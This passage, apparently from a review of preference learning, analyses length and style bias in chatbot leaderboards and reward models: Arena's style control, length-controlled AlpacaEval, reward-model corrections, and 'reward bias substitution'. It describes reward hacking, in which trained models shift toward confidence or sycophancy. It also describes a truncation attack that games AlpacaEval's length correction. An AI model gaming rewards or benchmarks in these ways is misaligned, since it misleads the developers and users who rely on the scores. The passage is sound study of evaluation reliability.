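To convert 0.249 into a change in win probability, we need to know what one unit of the feature is. LMSYS doesn't define "normalize", but it does explain that the coefficients have to be on a common scale before anyone can compare them. The natural reading is that it divided each feature by its standard deviation. In that case, between two equally strong models, a response that is one standard deviation longer than its rival wins

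$$\sigma(0.249) \approx 56.2\%$$

of the time, a gain of 6.2 percentage points. That is worth about 43 Elo points. The same advantage in length would raise a favourite's chance of winning from 70% to 75%, because a fixed change in log odds moves the probability less when it is already far from 50%. One standard deviation more lists would raise an even chance to only 50.8%.

The effect of length on a particular pair depends on the standard deviation. If it were 0.3, an illustrative figure, a 20-token response would have a 43% chance against an equally good 40-token one, and a 500-token response would have a 49.6% chance against one of 520. If LMSYS had not divided the fraction by the standard deviation, the 20-token response would have a 48% chance, and no difference in length could raise an even chance above 56.2%.

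### Tone and emojis

By 2025, models on Arena had become noticeably more expressive. In April of that year, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added each response's emoji count and tone to the regression. A language model sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the subject was.

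Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.2381. If the scaling was the same as before, a response one standard deviation longer had a 55.9% chance of winning. The coefficient had dropped slightly from 0.249, but the models and the other features in the regression had changed too, so the drop doesn't show that voters cared less about length. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285 and a neutral one −0.0258. The coefficient for emojis was slightly negative (−0.0039), so there was no sign that emojis won votes once the regression included tone.

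Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking adjusted for style and sentiment, while Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result had already caused a dispute. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Its fall would be expected if some of that customization targeted tone and presentation, but the fall can't show what Meta did.

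The researchers also reported raw win rates, with very positive responses beating neutral ones 64% of the time. The coefficients suggest a much smaller effect. If each tone is coded as present or absent, the coefficients for very positive and neutral differ by 0.054, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 51.4%. Most of the raw advantage would then come from other differences between the responses, such as their length or the models that wrote them.

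### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues, whose work LMSYS cites, had already used regression to estimate AlpacaEval win rates at equal length. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, their regression is

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' strengths. The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh function makes each further increase count for less. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $d_x$, because the baseline may be much better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result still works as a win rate,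 so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Each model has its own length coefficient, $\phi_m$, whereas Arena uses one for all models. The researchers fit most of the regression separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

They tested the method by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in per cent before and after the correction.

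| | Concise | Standard | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

After the correction, asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by less than two points and didn't raise Mixtral's. It still raised Claude 2.1's by five, so the correction didn't fully remove the effect of such prompts. Some of the remaining gain may have been a fair reward for useful detail.

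The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with so few models the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). In early 2024 Arena didn't yet control for style, so its rankings included the voters' own preference for length. The closer match suggests that the correction removed an effect specific to AlpacaEval, such as a stronger preference for length in the GPT-4 judge or developers' efforts to exploit it, but it doesn't show that either ranking was free of length bias.

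The length correction predicts what a model's win rate would be if its responses were the same length as the baseline's, even if the model rarely writes responses of that length. The correction raised Claude 2's win rate from 17.2% to 28.2%, but the baseline's responses were nearly twice as long as Claude 2's, so the corrected score is a prediction about responses Claude 2 seldom wrote.

A developer could also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's responses and cut them to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But since nearly all the bad responses were now short, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

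The scores themselves are now history, since the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a similar leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). People use Scale's chat application for their own purposes, and it occasionally shows them a response from their current model next to one from another model. They can prefer either response or call both good or both bad. Responses won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer.

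Scale AI controls for differences in the number of tokens, the number of Markdown elements (the codes that produce headings, lists and bold text) and loading time. The regression also allows for any advantage that a model has from already being part of the conversation. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it clearly enough for their confidence intervals not to overlap. These were some of the ranks in September 2025:

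| | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Scale's leaderboard, which controls for style, ranked GPT-5 Chat first. Without that control, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first. The two Gemini models wrote the longest responses and lost the most when Scale controlled for length.

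The Markdown control helped o3 for a different reason. OpenAI's API didn't consistently return o3's responses in Markdown, and Scale showed them unchanged. Voters may have rated o3 lower because of plain text that had more to do with the API than with the quality of its answers. There is a good case for removing the effect of formatting here.

### Hidden causes of length and quality

Style control gives each model its own strength coefficient, which helps separate a model's strength from its wordiness. It estimates the effect of length largely by comparing votes on the same models across different prompts. If a model wins more often when its responses are longer than usual, the length coefficient goes up.

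But the coefficient also picks up whatever made the model write more on those prompts. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Suppose that voters respond to length with weight $\lambda$ and to useful content with weight $\delta$, and that a response one standard deviation longer usually has $\kappa$ more units of content. A regression that includes length but not content then gives a coefficient of about

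$$\gamma \approx \lambda + \delta\kappa.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the apparent effect of length is 0.25, almost exactly what LMSYS found. In this example, four fifths of that effect comes from a preference for content.

It's possible to work out what happens to a model's score in that case. If a model's responses are longer than its rivals' by $a_\ell$ and have $a_c$ more content, its advantage after the correction is

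$$\lambda a_\ell + \delta a_c - (\lambda + \delta\kappa)\,a_\ell = \delta\,(a_c - \kappa a_\ell).$$

With style control, a model gets credit only for content beyond what responses of that length usually contain. If its responses are one standard deviation longer and have the usual extra content for that length, style control reduces its advantage from 0.25 to zero. Removing only the voters' bias towards length would leave an advantage of 0.20. A style-controlled ranking therefore comes closer to measuring how much content a model fits into a given length than how useful its answers are.

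The same problem can inflate the rating of a model that often refuses requests. Refusals are short and usually lose when the user wanted an answer. When a 20-token refusal loses to a 400-token answer, the length fraction is −0.90, close to its minimum of −1, so style control attributes part of the loss to length. This is a milder version of the truncation attack on AlpacaEval, because all models share the length coefficient and one model can do little to change it.

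### Features that come with a better answer

Loading time shows how controlling for a feature can go wrong when a model's strengths also affect that feature. A model that "thinks" before answering makes the user wait longer, but may give better answers to hard questions. Scale found that longer loading times were associated with more votes. Scale suggests that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that there may be an unobserved cause. Better answers are an obvious candidate, because few people would choose to wait longer for the same text.

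If loading time is partly a proxy for answer quality, controlling for it removes some of the benefit of thinking. Without any controls, the thinking and ordinary versions of Claude Opus 4.1 shared second place. Controlling for loading time alone put the thinking version seventh and the ordinary version fourth.

Scale concludes that thinking models don't consistently do better in everyday conversation. It bases this on both the adjusted ranking and a direct comparison of each Claude model with and without thinking. Thinking helped on harder prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were more common. The adjusted ranks could therefore easily mislead someone who wants a model for hard problems.

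Length and formatting raise the same issue when they help the reader, because at equal style only a model's direct effect counts.

### One coefficient for every prompt and voter

Style control also assumes that style and strength add up in log odds, so extra length helps a wrong answer as much as a right one. The regression has no term for one model being better at short answers and another at long ones, so the adjusted ranking is the same at 50 words as at 500. The separate length coefficients in AlpacaEval allow for such differences, but then the ranking depends on the length chosen for the comparison.

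A single coefficient also doesn't distinguish between prompts. Suppose that an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.8 to a response's log odds of winning on half of all prompts and subtracts 0.3 on the other half. The average effect is 0.25. Suppose also that two models differ only in when they write an extra standard deviation. Model D does so only on prompts where voters prefer the extra length, and Model E only on prompts where they don't.

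| | Average effect of length on votes | Deduction by style control | Left in the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | +0.40 | 0.125 | +0.275 |
| Model E | −0.15 | 0.125 | −0.275 |

Style control deducts the same amount from both models because their responses are equally long on average. They still end up 0.55 apart, though they differ only in style. We may well want to reward D for judging correctly when to write more, but then the adjusted score doesn't measure substance alone.

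In Arena's data, the effect of style depends on the request. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to prompts such as "Roast me", where users want the chatbot to be rude. Voters also differ in how much length matters to them, as they did in PRISM, so a correction based on the average voter corrects too much for some people and too little for others.

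### How Arena uses style control now

Style control began as an addition to the main leaderboard. A copy of an early-2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a separate column for the style-controlled rank. A preview version of Grok-3 is first in the ordinary ranking there and third in the controlled one.

Style control is now part of Arena's standard method. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding features, "which we use for style control", among its reasons for using Bradley–Terry. Arena publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control, so readers can see how much the correction matters for a particular model. It has also released its ranking code. The package, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, includes an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard. Anyone who prefers different features can refit the regression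 on the votes that Arena has made public.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so it made the ranking without style control the default for search while it studied the difference. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat.

Arena has since used the same technique to control for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression for text, vision, search and documents.

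Correcting for position is much easier to defend than correcting for length. Being on the left doesn't make a response better, so removing that effect removes nothing a user would value. Correcting for a shared company is less clear-cut, because a response that fits well with the earlier conversation may be more useful to the user.

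## Reward models that separate length from quality

Style control corrects a ranking after people have voted, so a poor correction misleads readers of the leaderboard. Correcting the reward used in training is riskier because the language model learns to exploit the correction's errors. To correct the reward, developers can change the preference data, how the reward model learns from that data, the objective that trains the language model, or the scores of a finished reward model.

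### Balancing the preference data

If longer responses win too often in the training data, developers can drop some of those wins. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between winner and loser, then removed pairs until, for example, responses 20 tokens longer than the alternative won as often as responses 20 tokens shorter. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy on test pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing and below the 55.7% from always choosing the longer response.

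Balancing WebGPT means removing at least 11% of the pairs, the gap between 55.7% and 44.3%. Losing that much data would hardly lower accuracy by nine points on its own. The drop in accuracy fits the earlier evidence that this reward model had learned little besides length.

Balancing also removes the credit that longer responses earn for their extra content. In the earlier style-control example, a response one standard deviation longer gained 0.05 from length itself and 0.20 from the extra content that usually comes with it. Dropping pairs until length no longer predicts the winner lowers the weight of length by the full 0.25. A reward model that fitted the balanced data perfectly would therefore give length a weight of −0.20, and a longer response with the usual extra content would score no higher than a short one.

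Developers can also add preference pairs instead of removing them. RRM, a method from 2025, matches each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as losers. A long off-topic answer then loses to a short on-topic one, which teaches the reward model not to reward length without relevance. The added pairs do much less to discourage padding in answers that stay on topic. Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's guarantee depends on an assumed causal graph and on the rule that an off-topic response always loses.

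### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN (2024) leaves the data alone and gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y).$$

Training fits the sum of $r_L$ and $r_Q$ to the votes under the Bradley–Terry model, while pushing the correlation between $r_L$ and length up and the correlation between $r_Q$ and length towards zero. The developer then discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$ to train the language model. The length head does the same job as the length term in style control and has the same weakness, because the reward for useful detail that correlates with length can end up in the discarded head.

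A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee that the quality score ignores length either. If the score rises up to 400 words and then falls at the same rate, the correlation can be zero even though the score depends heavily on length. Zhao and colleagues therefore fit a curve relating reward to length. They first train an ordinary reward model, biases included, and then train a small network to predict its rewards from response length alone. In the last stage, training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The small network updates its curve, and the reward model learns to predict the votes while keeping its scores as uncorrelated with the curve as possible. The fitted curves rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly at the end, so a constant penalty per word would have been wrong over much of the range.

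On Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, this made the reward model less accurate when people had preferred the longer response and more accurate when they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy doesn't mean the model got worse at judging quality, since a model that only counted words would be right every time people preferred the longer response. That's a fair point about those pairs, but without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell whether the correction removed only the model's reliance on length or also some of its ability to judge quality.

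### A length term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to correct, so the correction has to go into its loss. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an objective that charges $\alpha$ for every token:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

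Here $|y|$ is the length of the response. Solving for the reward, as Rafailov and colleagues did for the original DPO, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha\,|y| + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and putting this into Bradley–Terry gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big).$$

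The last term favours long winners even though the aim is shorter answers. It explains part of the vote by length, which leaves the language model less to learn from a long winner. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser. The length term is then 1, so the formula gives the winner a 73% chance before training has changed any probabilities. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the formula gives it only a 27% chance. The size of each update is proportional to the probability the formula gives to the loser, so at the start the model learns about 2.7 times as much from the short winner as from the long one.

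Lamparth and colleagues note that the ideal solution is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty per token, although training on a fixed set of votes may not reach it. The developer also chooses $\alpha$ by hand, so it need not match the size of the bias in the votes. Other variants change how DPO counts tokens. Its log-ratio is a sum over all tokens in a response, so longer responses contribute more terms. SimPO and SamPO normalise for length in different ways.

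### Requests that need a longer answer

A fixed-rate length penalty does not depend on what the user asked for. One common version deducts 0.001 points per character, so a 3,000-character essay loses 3 points and a 300-character reply loses 0.3. If the user asked for an essay, the penalty pushes the model towards an answer that is too short.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, whose title refers to responses that are too long or too short. According to Zhao and colleagues, their method adds a prompt analyser that adjusts the weights in the reward to suit each prompt. This makes sense if the best length varies between tasks, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume. But the correction then depends on how well the analyser can infer from the prompt how much the user wants to read.

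*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach the reward model about length requests directly. An ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two responses, whereas a response-conditioned comparison keeps the response fixed and varies the prompt by adding a length requirement. For instance, a 150-word explanation satisfies a request for fewer than 200 words but not a request for fewer than 100. Since the response is the same in both cases, the reward model can't get the comparison right by favoring long or short text and has to take the requirement into account. Most users don't state a length, however, and when they don't, the reward model still has to learn from ordinary votes how much detail is worth having.

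### Correcting a finished reward model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it or collecting new votes. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. Their method has three steps:

1. Score a large batch of responses and record the length of each.
2. Estimate the average reward at every length. They use local regression, which fits a line through nearby points and gives less weight to distant points and outliers.
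3. Subtract the estimated average from each response's reward.

Suppose a 1,800-character response gets a reward of 3.0 and a competing 600-character response gets 2.4. If responses of those lengths average 2.5 and 1.5, subtracting those averages gives corrected rewards of 0.5 and 0.9, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

The method can recover the true reward only if length carries no information about quality. Huang and colleagues state this as an assumption about the true difference in reward between two responses, $\Delta^*$, given their lengths:

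$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^* \mid \ell_1, \ell_2\big] = 0.$$

The method assumes that length doesn't predict quality, so knowing only that one response has 1,800 characters and another has 600 gives no reason to expect either to be better. If longer responses do tend to contain more that users value, the average reward at each length includes that value, and step 3 subtracts it along with the bias. The other assumptions are milder: the bias must change gradually with length, and the batch must include enough responses of every length.

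Correcting the rewards for 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on a single processor, and the reported gains are consistent. The correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with larger gains for models that had a stronger bias toward length. It also brought reward models' rankings of 184 language models closer to GPT-4's rankings and to human preferences. Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to choose training pairs for DPO, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose for all four combinations of language model and reward model.

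These tests favor the method in two ways. Length-controlled win rates already discount length, so they can't show whether the correction removed useful detail. On RewardBench, the researchers also estimated the average reward at each length from the benchmark's own 5,970 responses. They didn't use the labels, but they did fit the correction to the same responses they tested it on.

Other methods intervene inside the reward model while it computes a score. For example, Fein and colleagues use a linear probe to find a direction in the model's internal representation that tracks an unwanted feature, then remove that direction's contribution to the reward.

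### Why a correction can fail after training

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The correction can work on those responses but fail on the different ones that the language model, or policy, writes after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) describes one way this can happen. After a developer removes one bias from the reward, training can push the model towards another feature that the reward still favours.

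A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length and subtracts that part:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\ell(y).$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is length and $g$ is its coefficient in a regression of the reward on length and other features, such as expressed confidence and sycophancy. If the same regression is run on the corrected reward, using the responses from which $g$ was estimated, the coefficient on length is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so measuring length bias again on those responses can't show that the correction will work on others.

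What happens in training depends on how features go together in the starting model's responses. Lamparth and colleagues work through a simple case with three features that follow a normal distribution, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three with a weight of 1, although only quality has any true value. Removing the weight on length then changes the average of any feature $j$ in the fully trained model's responses by

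$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, j)}{\beta},$$

where the covariance measures how far length and feature $j$ rise together in the starting model's responses. If that model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance with confidence is negative, and confidence rises after the correction even though nobody has changed the reward for it. A weaker KL penalty, meaning a smaller $\beta$, makes the rise larger.

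### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify reward corrections by comparing a language model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any other unwanted feature changed on average.

| | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
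| True quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would fix it. It can also occur because the feature was partly useful and removing it also removed something of value, which rescaling generally can't repair. The classification has another category for corrections whose outcome depends on the audit data, as when a correction estimated from human labels succeeds but the same procedure applied to a language model's labels fails.

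The definitions count any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease, but in practice the direction of the change matters as much as its presence. A length correction that made answers both better and less sycophantic would count as a "contaminated success", although most developers would welcome it.

### Why a fixed benchmark can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from audit responses can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. Their proof uses the three-feature example with four different starting models, and the reward model, the correction and the audit responses are the same in all four cases.

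| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Falls | Falls slightly | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

Any benchmark score based on the audit responses is the same in all four rows. This holds for ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and any combination of such scores, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every audit response. Confidence falls in the two middle rows, but the proof also holds for a correlation of −0.5, in which case it rises.

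The proof is short because the four cases differ only in the starting model, and a fixed benchmark contains no information about that model. The result doesn't hold if developers sample the audit responses from the starting model and know $\beta$. They can then predict the outcome by giving more weight to responses that the reward favours, using the formula for the optimum to calculate how much more often the trained model would write them. This prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

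A benchmark that only checks which of two responses scores higher also misses changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. A correction nearly always changes this scale, so it can alter how strongly training favors high-reward responses without changing any benchmark result. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good training results in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model after PPO.

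The companion result is more encouraging, showing that measuring true quality and every listed feature in both trained models' responses is enough to identify the outcome. This nearly restates the definitions, which refer to those same measurements. It also requires a measure of true quality, and developers use preference scores because they usually lack one. In practice, they would have to rely on partial substitutes such as factual accuracy.

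### What the theory assumes

The theory covers single responses, not conversations, and assumes that training reaches the optimum for its reward and KL penalty. It compares averages, so it would show no change if half the responses became more confident and the other half became less confident by the same amount. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed, which isn't always possible with text. For example, a ten-word answer can't contain twelve headings.

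The most important assumption is that developers can list the unwanted features. Formally, a feature is unwanted, or spurious, if it adds no information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known. Length often doesn't meet this definition because longer answers can be more complete. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who sets out to remove a feature has already declared it unwanted. That is true, but the theory then assumes an answer to whether length belongs on the list, which votes alone couldn't settle.

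### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The clearest example of harmful substitution comes from the training experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues charged a small Llama model for every 100 tokens. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each size of penalty. These were the averages without a penalty and with the largest one:

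| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Expressed confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third row shows the probability that the model expresses more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence was uninformative. TriviaQA consists of open-ended trivia questions, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which accuracy stayed about the same. The change in the model's tendency to give up a correct answer under pressure from a user wasn't statistically significant.

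The penalty made responses 17% shorter, as intended, but it also lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 percentage points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered it a success.

It isn't clear, though, that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence, as the name "substitution" suggests. Confidence rose by only four points, far less than accuracy fell. Under these definitions, a fall in quality together with any change in another unwanted feature counts as harmful substitution, whatever the mechanism. If nobody had measured confidence, the same run would have looked like overcorrection. Under either label, the reward no longer favoured the model that gave better answers.

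Other features may be just as closely tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster in the sample to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour telling users that they did nothing wrong. When the researchers asked the models for a yes-or-no verdict instead, they found no reliable link between the verdict and length.

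### Pooled responses and responses to the same prompt

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models. By the usual standard, it almost eliminated the length bias, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on responses to AlpacaEval prompts.

That correlation pooled responses to different prompts. When the researchers compared responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before, but in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models favoured longer responses after the correction, and the four newer ones had a stronger correlation with length than before.

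A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The slope of reward against length in pooled data is a weighted average of the slope among responses to the same prompt and the slope between prompts:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = w\,b_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{between}},$$

where $w$ is the share of the variation in length that occurs within prompts. Suppose that $w$ is 0.5, the slope within prompts is 0.1 and the slope between prompts is 0.5. The pooled slope is then 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 for each unit of length brings the pooled slope to zero, but it changes the slope within prompts from 0.1 to −0.2. The reward model now has a bias against length that is twice as strong as its original bias in favour of it.

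If prompts that call for long answers tend to receive lower rewards, the error is in the opposite direction. This could explain the result on GSM8K, where harder problems need longer solutions. In both cases, the relationship between length and reward across prompts is irrelevant to training, which depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare. A safer correction would estimate the effect of length from several responses to each prompt.

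The researchers then let each reward model pick the best of several responses. With the correction, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and on GSM8K one reward model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate. Two of the declines were larger than the researchers' margin for noise. The correction helps in some cases, but the near-zero pooled correlation doesn't predict which ones. The probe-based method of Fein and colleagues did better, improving the selected responses for four of the five reward models.

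### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish successful mitigation. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. These were by Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang and Fein and their colleagues, and the evidence for the last two came from the new tests. Another twelve reported that responses improved after training or selection, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure how the correction affected the quality of the trained or selected responses.

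This doesn't mean that the 30 methods failed. The twelve with improvements may well have worked, and most researchers could hardly have met a standard that nobody had formulated yet. It is more telling that none of the 30 measured how much confidence models expressed after training. Hedges add length and reward models penalise them, so expressed confidence is one of the first things a length correction is likely to change.

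For future methods, Lamparth and colleagues recommend four kinds of evidence:

- results from responses that the corrected reward has selected or trained a model to write, including their correctness
- changes in features other than the target, with length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum
- the scale of the rewards before and after the correction
- results for at least two starting models from different families.

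They also advise checking that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the result, since such constants don't affect training but can affect an estimated correction. A method that passes every check may still shift pressure onto features that nobody measured.

### BiasReducer

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for several features together and chooses which ones for each dataset. It can correct for length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The reward models it edits, like many others, compute the score as $w^\top h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the response and $w$ is a list of weights, the only part that BiasReducer changes.

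It first learns a signal for each feature from natural differences between responses and from rewrites that deliberately add or remove the feature. It then finds the direction $C$ in the internal representation that varies with this signal and reduces the weight along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

The method uses validation data to choose the strength $\lambda$, limiting how much the edit can reduce accuracy. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the rewards. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four.

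The combined version raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Fine-tuning the same models with an adapted version of RRM raised it by only 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

Two of these benchmarks can't distinguish a neutral reward model from one that penalizes length or style. Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A program that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better response always has the plainer style, so a program that always chose the plainer response would also score 100%.

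Some of the edits do go past neutral. From the formula, and ignoring the other edits, the covariance between the reward and the feature's signal on the training data becomes

$$w'^\top C = (1-\lambda)\,w^\top C.$$

The remaining length preference is zero when $\lambda$ is 1. For one small Qwen reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, the combined version used a length edit with a strength of 1.5, which reverses the preference for length and leaves it half as strong. The single-edit version gained 4.0 points on this benchmark at a strength of 1, and 16.4 points at the strength that the method chose. Most of this reward model's gain therefore seems to come from reversing the length preference, not just removing it, which helps only where people preferred the shorter response.

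Results after training are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two language models with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of a Mistral reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10 and also judged them for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
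| Trained with original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Trained with edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Trained with original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Trained with edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the edited reward made both models' responses shorter and less sycophantic. Judged quality improved for Qwen and did not change for Llama. The evaluation meets much of the recommended standard because it uses responses from trained models, includes two starting models from different families, and tracks length and sycophancy. However, it covers only one reward model, the one whose accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict had improved the most.

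The training results also don't include measures of expressed confidence or factual accuracy. A quality rating doesn't replace them, because a judge can miss errors in confident text, as the crowdworkers did in Hosking and colleagues' study. BiasReducer can edit the reward for confidence and hedging directly, which might prevent the problem, but these results don't show whether it did. An obvious test would be to run both versions of the Llama model on TriviaQA, where the same model lost 15 points under a plain length penalty.

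## Annotators who weight the same qualities differently

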